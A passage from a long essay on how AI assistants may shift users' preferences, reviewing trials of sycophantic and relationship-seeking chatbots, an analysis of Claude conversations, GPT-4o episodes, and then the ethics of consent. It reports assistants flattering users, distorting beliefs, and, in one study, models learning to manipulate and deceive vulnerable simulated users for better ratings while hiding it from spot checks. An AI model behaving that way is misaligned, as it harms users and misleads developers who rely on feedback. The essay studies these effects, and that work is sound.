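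In one test described in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half used a sycophantic chatbot and half used one that didn't simply affirm them. Afterwards, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves more in the right than the other group did, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. They also rated their chatbot's answers 9 percent higher in quality and trusted it more.

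Straight after the chat, the researchers measured what people intended to do, but they didn't check whether those people later apologised. If the other chatbot encouraged people to see their opponent's side, some of the gap may come from its good influence.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used for comparison a neutral chatbot that set out several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In one test of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Neither measure is the same as whether participants thought they were right, so the result doesn't contradict Cheng's, but it suggests caution about how much one conversation can harm a friendship.

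Their main experiment lasted three weeks and divided 1,364 Americans into four groups. Three groups were given a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth was given none. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, on subjects chosen because easy approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

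Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, an effect size of 0.20. They spent as much time with other people as before, but the standard they compared their friends with seems to have changed. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction.

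Users of the sycophantic chatbot also became more inclined than the neutral group to take personal problems to the chatbot instead of to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. This is closer to a changed preference than anything in the stock experiment, because it concerns where people want to turn in general and it lasted through all three weeks. But the participants were still using the chatbot every other day when they answered. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects would grow or level off over months.

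The group with no chatbot is a limited comparison because it filled in only the first and last surveys, with nothing to do in between. The results on satisfaction and advice come from comparing one chatbot with another, so they show what sycophancy adds, but not whether three weeks with even a neutral chatbot made people less satisfied with their friends than they would otherwise have been.

In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

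### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out again. In some addictions, the two diverge. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether people's drive to return to an assistant can also diverge from how much they like it.

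Researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. To control how friendly it was, they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, which they could add or subtract in exact amounts. At one extreme, the chatbot expressed feelings, joked and claimed to have had personal experiences. At the other, it was cold and formal. The researchers also randomly assigned whether each person talked about personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats.

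People initially rated the relationship-seeking chatbots as more engaging than the colder ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder ones more. But over the month, users of the relationship-seeking chatbots reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and they finished with a stronger desire for future AI companionship, by about 6 points. Both effects were largest for moderately relationship-seeking chatbots. The typical model released in 2025 was close to that level on the researchers' measure.

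People noticed the chatbot's memory, but it had almost no effect on liking or attachment. They saw a chatbot with memory as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. Together with the Google DeepMind trial, this suggests that a chatbot's manner and the habit of using it matter more than what it has stored, at least over a few weeks.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure means little by itself, because about 68 percent came to want it more and 41 percent came to like it less. If the two changes were unrelated, 28 percent would show both. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one, and for every 11 if they also discussed personal matters.

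The friendly chatbots had no measurable effect on users' mental health or social lives. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

The stronger wish for AI companionship is the best evidence of a changed preference in these experiments. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, accounted for people's earlier wishes, and asked about AI companionship in general, not just the chatbot in the study. However, they asked at the end of the month, when participants were losing their daily conversations and were saddest about it, so the wish might have faded later.

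A second group of 1,506 people talked to a chatbot only once and answered questions a month later. A friendlier chatbot made no detectable difference to how much they wanted companionship. This group wanted companionship less than the people who had talked to a chatbot all month, but Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

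The trials also found different changes over time. In this one, people felt less and less understood by their chatbots, while in Ibrahim's three-week experiment, feeling understood was the one measure that rose. The trials used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain the difference. Extending either trend to predict what happens after a year would be rash.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions in real conversations

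People in experiments talk about what the researchers ask them to. To see what happens when users choose their own topics, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models read the conversations. One model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

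Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways a conversation might harm a user. The assistant could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. The user could hand over value judgements, for example by asking whether a partner was a bad person and accepting the verdict. The user could also hand over actions that express their values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it. They called these "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether harm followed.

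Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software, which accounted for about 40 percent of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

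The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. Most of these users still held the belief. In 0.018 percent, users had acted on the assistant's words, regretted it, and said things like "it wasn't me". A completely persuaded user has no reason to complain, so a search for regret will miss people in final Alice's position.

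The study found no confirmed cases of distorted values, but its method was very unlikely to detect any. It graded whether users asked the assistant for moral verdicts, which people can do for years without changing what they value. It also analysed each conversation alone, with no record of the user's earlier views.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it. Users seem to rate harmful conversations favourably unless they notice the harm.

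Flagged conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have influenced people more, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been leaving ratings. The classifier's grades were within one level of human judges' grades more than 95 percent of the time, but it could still have rated a mild case as moderate. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use an assistant, so it can't show how many of the users who believed in conspiracies would have found encouragement elsewhere.

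### Two episodes with GPT-4o

OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o sycophantic with an update that it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. OpenAI later said that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that it had given more weight to early users' approval, which was the wrong decision. It also said that its checks before release had not included a test for sycophancy. The episode shows that users' approval can mislead a developer about whether a model is good for them. Three days was too short a time to show whether the update changed what anyone wanted, and OpenAI published no measurements of that.

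The second episode began in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, it said some users had wanted more time to move their work, including creative work, and had preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

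The protest fits what Kirk and colleagues found about people's sadness at losing a chatbot. It also fits a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o was better for some purposes and its users said so. To tell which is right, we would need to know how much these users wanted a warm chatbot before they had ever used one. The small number who remained may have been the most attached, or they may have been the people whose work depended on it most.

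### When approval becomes the training signal

Users' ratings do more harm if developers train models on them. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested this with simulated users before OpenAI's update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so a spot check would probably have found nothing wrong. Extra safety training and using other models to filter the training data helped in some cases but backfired in others.

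Here the incentive to influence users produced the expected behaviour, but the vulnerable users were simulated and the researchers had built settings that rewarded manipulation. In a later, less dramatic case, OpenAI's thumbs-up signal contributed to a model that flattered everybody, with no sign that it singled out vulnerable users.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used one Claude model to invent 3,600 conversations that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a response. Another Claude model wrote 32 answers to each, which the preference model scored. The rate of taking over hardly changed whether the researchers picked the best-scoring answer from a few or from many, which suggests that the scoring did not favour it.

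This evidence suggests that the scoring made the assistant neither more nor less likely to take over people's judgement, so any existing tendency to do so would remain. Raw thumbs-up ratings might have strengthened that tendency. However, the prompts were artificial, and choosing among finished answers is a milder test than training a model for weeks.

### What would show a lasting change of preference

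To test whether soothing assistants make people care less about their health, researchers could recruit people like Alice, who say they want to eat better, and measure how much they value a longer life against the pleasure of eating what they like. They could then randomly assign participants to a soothing assistant, a neutral one, or no assistant for advice about food. After three months, everyone would stop using the assistants. Six months later, a different team would measure the same preferences again without mentioning the assistant. The team might also offer a choice of grocery vouchers to see what people did as well as what they said.

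The group without an assistant would show how much people's tastes change over nine months anyway. The delay would separate a lasting change from a mood. Taking the measurements elsewhere would prevent the assistant from prompting the answers, as the transcript on the investors' screens might have done. Giving everybody the same accurate facts about cholesterol before the final questions would also help. If the groups then agreed, the assistant had probably changed what people believed about their health. If people with the soothing assistant still cared less about their health, that would be good evidence that the assistant had changed their preferences.

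Such a trial would have to be large. By a standard rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. For an effect of 0.20, like the drop in social satisfaction, each group would need 400 people. If only 40 percent of the effect remained, as with political attitudes after a month, *d* would be 0.08 and each group would need 2,500 people, compared with the roughly 340 that Ibrahim and colleagues had.

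The group without an assistant would also be hard to maintain now that so many people use AI. Some participants would ask a chatbot about dinner despite promising not to, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Others would drop out, and if the people who disliked the soothing assistant left first, the results from those who remained would overstate its influence. Researchers could reduce both problems by following up with everyone they had assigned, including those who quit, and by asking for usage records instead of relying on participants' memory.

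## What consent can authorise when it changes the person who gave it

The researchers running such a trial would need every participant's consent. They would have to explain that one of the assistants might make people care less about their health, and participants could refuse or drop out halfway. A company that releases the same assistant to the public may ask only for a click on "Accept". The researchers would be treating people better, but even they would be asking for consent to change the preferences that people use to decide whether to consent.

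### What consent does

A dentist who drills a patient's tooth without her consent assaults her, but the same drilling is treatment if she agreed to it. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), calls consent valid when it releases someone from a duty, such as the dentist's duty to leave the patient's mouth alone. The patient may refuse even when that is bad for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. If he is competent to decide, doctors may not force it on him, even to save his life.

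Many philosophers base this rule on autonomy. The encyclopedia also quotes Gerald Dworkin's remark that he can move out of a house he dislikes if an architect ignored his wishes, but he cannot move out of his body. People can't simply leave their preferences behind either, and after those preferences change, they may not want to.

Much influence needs no consent. A friend who praises a film may change Alice's taste without wronging her, and a busy nurse need not explain the remote risks of a clean needle before drawing blood. According to the encyclopedia, the case for requiring consent grows with the risk of an intervention, its impact on a person's life, and how far it involves private matters or disputed values. It also grows when the practitioner has conflicts of interest and little supervision. By most of these criteria, there is little reason to require consent for an assistant that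 learns to give Alice short answers. There is much more reason to require it for one that influences how much she cares about living to eighty, which would need something closer to the consent a surgeon must obtain.

### The conditions in medicine, data law and interface design

*Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) divides consent into seven elements. The patient must be competent and decide voluntarily. The doctor discloses the material information and recommends a plan. The patient must understand both, decide in favour of the plan and authorise it. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of American doctors mentioned permission or agreement when asked what informed consent meant. Most seem to have thought it meant giving patients information.

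Beauchamp and Faden also separate two meanings of "consent". In the first, a person intentionally authorises a plan that they substantially understand, without being controlled by anyone else. In the second, consent is any approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may consent in the first sense and find that the hospital can't accept it. An adult may sign a valid form without understanding it, and a click on "Accept" may likewise satisfy the rules without being consent in the first sense.

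For many assistants, those rules include the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Commission says that consent under the GDPR requires a positive act and must be for a specific purpose. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), adds that silence, inactivity and boxes ticked in advance do not count as consent.

Interface researchers have a third list, taken from campaigns against sexual assault. Those campaigns replaced "no means no" with "yes means yes", so that a person must ask for and receive a clear yes. *Yes* (Im, Dimond and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea of affirmative consent to social platforms. They argue that consent must be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome.

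| Condition | Medical ethics | GDPR | Affirmative consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The person can understand and decide | Children must be 16, or as young as 13 in some countries, to consent to online services without a parent | Not listed |
| Information | Main risks, benefits and alternatives | Who will use the data and why | Correct and accessible to everyone |
| Voluntariness | Nobody coerces or controls the person | Refusing brings no disadvantage | Freely given and enthusiastic |
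| Scope | A particular treatment | Separate consent for separate uses | A particular action or person |
| Withdrawal | At any time, for research and invasive treatment | At any time, as easily as consenting | At any time |
| Effort | Not listed | Plain language and an easy way out | Nobody says yes because saying no is too much trouble |

The lists overlap a good deal, but they address different problems. The GDPR's conditions concern what a company does with personal data, and consent is only one of six legal grounds for using it. A company could therefore meet every condition in the GDPR column without asking Alice whether it may change her attitude to food. Im and colleagues say their list works best for what people do to one another. They admit that it does not clearly explain the harm of misinformation, which arises because people come to believe what they read. An assistant that changes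 its user's mind is closer to that case than to an unwanted message from a stranger.

### Telling users how they will change

Dougherty describes a doctor who doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he signs the consent form. His signature doesn't justify the operation, because the doctor had a duty to put him in a good position to decide, and the patient signed only because the doctor failed in that duty.

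The provider of an adaptive assistant would have trouble giving Alice a comparable warning, since it doesn't know how she will change. In another pair of Dougherty's cases, two researchers each give a patient a radium enema. The first, in 1900, discloses every risk known at the time. The second, in 2000, keeps quiet about the radioactivity. Only the second patient can complain that the researcher's silence invalidated his consent.

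Providers are somewhere between the two researchers. They can't predict what will happen to Alice, but they can read the trials, including the one in which a month with a friendly chatbot increased people's wish for AI companionship. Dougherty limits the duty of disclosure to what someone can reasonably be expected to know. Under that standard, a company with millions of conversations on file has little excuse for choosing not to study them.

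He also thinks people can sometimes take on risks they don't fully understand, as long as they know roughly how likely and how bad those risks are. A company could therefore warn that some users' priorities change over months of use. Nobody yet has good figures for how likely this is, though better trials could supply them. How bad it would be is harder to establish, because users may judge the change differently before and after it happens. Patients consider a blood clot bad both before and after an operation, whereas initial and final Alice would disagree about whether losing her worry was bad.

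Sometimes the information can't be given at all. Dougherty imagines a medic who finds a refugee trapped under a damaged shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers is safer for the spine but carries a 10 percent risk that the shelter will collapse and kill the refugee. The medic and the refugee share no language, so the medic gestures and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up doesn't authorise the move, since the refugee knows neither the risk nor the alternatives. On this view, the medic must instead act in the refugee's best interests. A company that can't explain to Alice what it may do to her is in a similar position, except that nobody will die if it leaves the feature off.

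However, a thumbs-down even from someone who knew so little would have made the move harder to justify, because refusing takes less knowledge than consenting. If Alice says "stop reassuring me", the assistant has a reason to stop whether or not she understands how it works.

### What a general click covers

In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) argues that people always consent to something under a description, and that their consent doesn't extend to the consequences of what they agreed to. Someone may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news. By the same reasoning, a user who lets an assistant remember her chats "to give more helpful answers" hasn't agreed to worry less about her heart, even if the assistant's memory has that effect.

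Taken strictly, O'Neill's point would leave consent covering very little, since everything has consequences that nobody listed. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, looks for a more workable rule. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* illustrates the options with the question of whether a friend who borrows her summer home may bring a dog. On one view, this depends on what Woodard privately meant to allow, and on another, it depends on what she communicated. Dougherty thinks it depends on the evidence about what she meant, including evidence that the friend ought to have gathered, for example by asking.

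Under his rule, a person can consent to more than they had in mind. If Woodard says "bring your dog" while picturing a golden retriever, the friend may bring a Labrador. A user who switches on personalisation thinking only of shorter answers has probably also permitted a friendlier tone, because people generally understand the word to include that. But Alice had told her assistant to help her eat better, which is strong evidence that she did not mean to let it soothe her out of trying. If there was any doubt, the assistant could have asked.

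Woodard objects that this rule is hard to apply because the two sides will often disagree about which interpretation is reasonable. The objection is serious for friends arguing over a dog, but less so for a company that writes the question, chooses when to ask it and can show an example of what it means.

A company might try to avoid such disputes by asking users to agree to any change. Dougherty gives the example of someone who agrees to a surprise and is then punched. They could fairly complain that they hadn't agreed to that, because open-ended consent covers only the sorts of thing that both people could expect. But Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent can't be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. A broad request can be good enough for small adaptations of a familiar kind.

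### Refusing a tool one needs

The GDPR allows for the possibility that people agree because they have no real choice. A passage on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website says that consent isn't free if a person can't refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". The DPO Centre's *Recital 43* adds a presumption that consent isn't free when a company makes a service conditional on data it doesn't need to provide that service. The National Law Review reports that European regulators reject "cookie walls", which keep visitors out of a website until they accept tracking.

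Memory is a harder case than tracking because it does make an assistant more useful. A user who refuses it will get worse advice on anything that depends on what she said last month, and no company could prevent that. The encyclopedia describes a similar puzzle about a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial. Some philosophers call his consent involuntary because he has no decent alternative. But by that reasoning, a rich patient whose only hope is an unpleasant drug couldn't consent to take it either, which seems absurd. One reply is that an offer undermines consent only if the offer itself takes options away, as a robber's does but the trial's doesn't.

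On that view, a company that offers Alice a personalised assistant has added to her options, and her wish to have it doesn't make her consent less free. An employer that orders its staff to use one has taken an option away. The offer may also take options away slowly. Someone who has asked an assistant about everything for two years may have lost touch with the friends she used to ask, partly because of the assistant, so refusing it now would leave her worse off than refusing it at the start.

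The encyclopedia also mentions the remedy of giving the poor man the drug whether or not he joins the trial. Similarly, a company could sell its assistant to people who keep memory off at the same price and, as far as possible, with the same abilities.

### Withdrawing after the change

Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful, but the EDPB says the company must then stop using the data. This works reasonably well for data. But if Alice withdraws, the company stops using her chats, and she still wants what a year of the assistant's advice has taught her to want.

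She may also have no wish to withdraw. In a similar case from Dougherty, a doctor gives an anxious patient a sedative, knowing that it makes people think less clearly and care less about risks, and then proposes an operation. The patient agrees because of these side effects. His consent is invalid, and the doctor can't appeal to it because the doctor put him in a worse position to decide.

Final Alice can follow an argument, remember what her doctor said and explain her reasons, so unlike a sedated person, she would pass any ordinary test of capacity. If a change in what people care about were enough to destroy capacity, nobody who had grown up or fallen in love could consent to anything. Her case is still like the sedative one because an assistant that has spent months playing down a risk, and then asks whether she is happy to accept it, has helped to produce her answer. A provider that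 allowed this can't use her consent to justify continuing, but it could still rely on her consent to other things, such as remembering her taste in films.

It can't rely on her continued use either, since, as O'Neill warns, people who don't object may not have noticed what is happening or may fear the consequences of objecting.

### Solove's argument about data

Each of these conditions can be improved by asking more often and explaining more. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), explained why this soon becomes too much for people to manage. Even a person who read and understood every request for her data would have too many companies to deal with. Harm may also come from combining facts that were each harmless when she shared them, so she can't judge it when she consents. And the benefit is immediate, while the harm is uncertain and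 may come years later. The dilemma, for Solove, is that letting governments decide for everyone instead would deny people the freedom to make choices about their own data.

Preference change makes his second problem worse. A company could at least describe how it might combine Alice's address with her shopping. An assistant's influence is harder to describe in advance because it also depends on Alice, whose reaction to each reply affects the next. Im and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask for consent that is both specific and unburdensome. They suggest using software to reduce the burden, for example by letting people set a rule once and apply it to many cases. An assistant could do this well, but Alice would then be relying on it to decide which of its own influences to ask her about.

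### Choices that nobody can make in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that Alice still could not work out some choices, even if she had unlimited time and the company told her all it knew. Paul imagines a person who has the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires say they love their new lives, but that no human can understand what it is like.

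Paul thinks having a first child resembles this because it teaches parents something they couldn't have learned from any description, and it may change what they care about most. In the usual method of rational choice, people consider how good each outcome would be for them and how likely it is. Paul argues that before the child is born, they can't know how good being parents would be for them, and they don't yet have the values by which they will judge it. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

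One objection is that people can ask those who have already made the change. A couple may not know what parenthood feels like, but they can find out how many parents are glad of it, much as patients consult survival rates. Paul replies that people want to make such decisions from their own point of view, not just as average members of a group. The vampires' enthusiasm is also questionable as evidence, because it comes from people who now have a vampire's tastes. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that people can still choose rationally if they treat their future values as another uncertainty and give some weight to what their past, present and future selves want.

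Consent may require less than a fully rational choice does. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers think researchers have fulfilled their duty if they give people a fair opportunity to understand. Others think consent is still valid if people know how little they understand and want to go ahead anyway.

Paul's argument only partly applies to AI assistants. Alice can easily imagine chatting with one and, unlike would-be parents, she can try it for an afternoon first. Most of the effects in the trials were also small. But a couple deciding whether to have a child usually know the decision is large, and may talk about it for months. A user whose values change over several years of asking for advice may never face a decision that looks large, so she has no natural occasion to ask Paul's question about who she would become.

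### Therapy, school, vows and medicine

People nevertheless agree to be changed all the time, and few of us think their consent is invalid. A man who is afraid of flying pays a therapist to rid him of the fear. A novice enters a convent hoping to stop wanting much of what she wants now. Patients take antidepressants that may alter how much ordinary pleasures matter to them. Parents send their children to school partly so that they will learn to love books. If these arrangements are acceptable, a change in the person who consented can't by itself invalidate the consent.

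That reply seems right, but it doesn't explain what makes these cases acceptable. The man on the therapist's couch chose the direction of the change and can see how it happens, so after twenty sessions about aeroplanes he knows why he is no longer afraid of them. Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn's view that hidden ways of changing preferences interfere with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. They contrast these hidden ways with learning and deliberate work on one's own character.

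He also has a therapist with professional duties, who may lose their licence for exploiting him. A good therapist would try to learn whether Alice's worries were excessive. Reassurance may help a healthy woman who is terrified of every headache, but Alice has health problems, and some of her worry is useful.

Catholic canon law protects novices differently, by requiring at least a year as a novice and at least three years under temporary vows before anyone takes permanent ones. A woman entering a convent therefore has several chances to leave, and each time she knows more about the life she would be choosing. Medicine has pauses too, since a doctor can review a prescription after six weeks and reduce the dose. School is the weakest comparison because small children don't consent to it. Parents and governments decide for them, and defend the decision by pointing to a public curriculum and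 inspectors.

A general-purpose assistant has few of these protections. It has no declared direction, because it helps with whatever comes up. Its provider has legal duties but may also earn more when people keep using the product, a conflict of interest that calls for stricter consent. Regulators and outside researchers can examine the model, though they will rarely know what it has been telling Alice. She can take a break whenever she likes, but nothing prompts her to.

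Users can give better consent to an assistant with a narrower job. The direction of change is known for an algebra tutor, and a teacher can check the results. It was also known for Alice's diet coach, because she had said she wanted to become healthier. If the coach had kept to that aim and led her to like vegetables, her consent would have been about as good as the nervous flyer's. The soothing assistant moved her in the opposite direction, so the comparison with therapy doesn't justify what it did.

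### Binding a later self

In her first instruction, Alice asked the assistant to help her and to refuse her later requests, as Ulysses asked his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he heard the Sirens. Psychiatrists call this a Ulysses contract. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that doctors should admit her to hospital if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, even if she then insists that she has never felt better.

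Doctors have good reason to honour her directive. She has been through such episodes before, so she knows what she will say and why she will be wrong to say it. Doctors can check the signs she listed. During the episode she may lack the capacity to decide, and in medical ethics an advance directive commonly guides decisions for patients who lack it. The arrangement also ends when she recovers, and she can then revoke the directive.

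A patient's earlier instructions carry much less weight if she still has capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors may not go ahead with a substantial treatment if a competent patient refuses it, even if she has repeatedly agreed to it before. Some rights may also be impossible to sign away, such as the right to leave a clinical trial. The encyclopedia describes "waiveable waivers", in which someone hands over a decision until she asks for it back, as easier to accept.

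Alice's instruction looks like a Ulysses contract without most of the safeguards. She set no time limit and listed no signs by which the assistant could tell a craving from a change of mind. Wanting a burger also doesn't take away a person's capacity to make decisions. Her new request should therefore generally override her earlier instruction, because it withdraws a permission, which requires less than granting one.

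Alice has asked for little, however, which counts in favour of holding her to it for a while. If the assistant declines to place an order, she can still walk to the restaurant, whereas a hospital that admits her locks the door. The less a refusal burdens the later self, the easier it is to justify. It may be enough for the assistant to remind her of what she said and offer to place the order in half an hour. A passing craving may fade in that time, but she will still want the order if she has thought it through. She could have chosen the delay herself when she gave the instruction, and set a date for the instruction to lapse.

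In some cases she should not have to wait at all. Her doctor may have told her that the original diagnosis was wrong, or she may be stuck at an airport where nothing else is open. Continuing to refuse would then defeat the purpose of her instruction. If the assistant held her to it for years, it would risk the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

A delay doesn't help if the assistant has talked her out of her worry, because the new attitude will still be there in half an hour. In that case, the earlier instruction deserves more weight, for the same reason that the doctor couldn't rely on the sedated patient. But the assistant should then tell her what it did, correct anything misleading it said, and remove the instruction if she still wants it gone.

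### Career advice with a long memory

Suppose Nadia, a hospital pharmacist, turns on an assistant's long-term memory in January to get better career advice. She tells it that she hopes to run a pharmacy in five years. In March, while asking how to cope with a noisy office, she mentions that she is autistic, and the assistant stores this. In June she asks whether to apply for a team leader post.

The stored fact could affect the answer. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) compared 345,000 responses from six language models to requests for advice, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. With the statement, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. Some of the 11 autistic people interviewed for the study found such advice affirming, while others found it infantilising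 and worried that it would hold people back. The study put the disclosure in the prompt rather than in a stored memory, and it didn't follow anyone's career. Still, if every answer is a little more cautious, Nadia might come to think of herself as someone who doesn't want to lead.

With one-off consent, the company asks her once, in January. This takes a single click and is enough to permit storing what she says about her work. It is poor evidence that she agreed to let a remark about office noise influence advice about promotion, because neither she nor the company had that use in mind. The permission also has no end date, so it will still apply when she has become a different sort of employee.

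With staged consent, the company asks again before using the memory in a new way. In January it asks to remember Nadia's jobs and qualifications. In March it asks separately whether to keep the fact that she is autistic and, if so, whether to use it only for questions about her working conditions. In June, before using it for the team leader question, the assistant could show her one answer written with the stored fact and one without. She would then see how the fact changes the advice she gets, which no notice in January could have described. She might decide that the cautious answer reflects a better understanding of her, or that it underestimates her.

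Staged consent depends on somebody recognising when a new stage begins. Storing a diagnosis is obviously a new stage, but a slight increase in caution every week is easy to miss, and the assistant may never do anything that looks like a reason to ask for consent again.

Periodic renewal doesn't depend on anyone spotting a change. The law has no general time limit on consent, as JD Supra explains, but the US Federal Trade Commission told the data company InMarket to renew people's consent to precise location tracking every six months. On that schedule, the assistant's company would ask Nadia again in July. By then the assistant would have been advising her for half a year, so if the company asked only "Keep memory on?", she would be likely to give the answer the assistant had prepared her to give.

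A better renewal would first show her what she wrote in January about running a pharmacy. If she no longer wants to, she may have sensibly changed her mind after watching her manager work every weekend, or she may have absorbed the assistant's caution. Comparing recent answers with and without the stored facts, spending a month with memory off, and talking to a colleague before she decides would help her tell which. But a lost ambition may not come back in a month, whereas a hospital can wait for a sedative to wear off before asking for consent.

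If Nadia doesn't reply, memory should switch off, since silence isn't consent. If she says no, the company should not keep asking. California's privacy law makes companies wait 12 months after an opt-out before asking again, according to JD Supra.

Three staged requests and two renewals a year would interrupt Nadia five times for one feature of one product, and fifty times if she used ten such products. She would soon be clicking yes without reading, as Solove would expect. The company should use one-off consent for minor matters such as her preferred length of answer, ask in stages about sensitive facts and new uses of them, and reserve the full renewal for advice that could change the course of her life.

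If Nadia renews in July, her consent covers the next six months. It doesn't excuse the company for not telling her in the spring that its assistant gave autistic users more cautious advice, if the company already knew.

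## When a preference shaped by an assistant is still the user's own

By July, Nadia may no longer want to run a pharmacy, and she may renew the assistant's permission partly for that reason. Her renewal counts for less if the change came from the assistant rather than from her. Philosophers have argued for half a century about what makes a desire a person's own. Two cases in which people end up equally content show how their answers differ.

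In one case, Alice's assistant soothes her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. In the other, Owen mentions that his aunt loved Bartók's string quartets. They sound like noise to him, but he suspects he is missing something. His assistant plays him thirty seconds at a time, tells him which instrument to follow, and asks what he heard. After a year he listens to the quartets most evenings and finds many of his old favourites dull.

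Most people will feel that Alice has lost something and Owen hasn't. This feeling seems to depend on more than the fact that bad food harms people and Bartók doesn't. If Owen's assistant had produced the same taste by telling him every day that only stupid people like pop songs, and praising him whenever he named a composer, his evenings would be just as harmless, but his love of the quartets would seem less his own.

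### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" looks at how a person's desires fit together at one time. It focuses on what Frankfurt calls second-order volitions, a kind of second-order preference in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. A willing addict is just as addicted but is glad of it. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

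According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt holds that people exercise free will by bringing their will into line with their second-order volitions. The willing addict doesn't have this freedom, because the craving would move him to take the drug even if he didn't want it to. But he still takes the drug freely and, in a line quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, "he has made his will his own".

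On this account, Alice's desire for burgers is her own if she is glad that it moves her, and the same is true of Owen's desire for Bartók. Alice used to resemble the unwilling addict, and the assistant's soothing ended her conflict. That looks like an improvement, but the soothing may have worked by making her stop caring which desire she acts on. She would then be a wanton about food, and a survey that measured only her satisfaction would not detect this.

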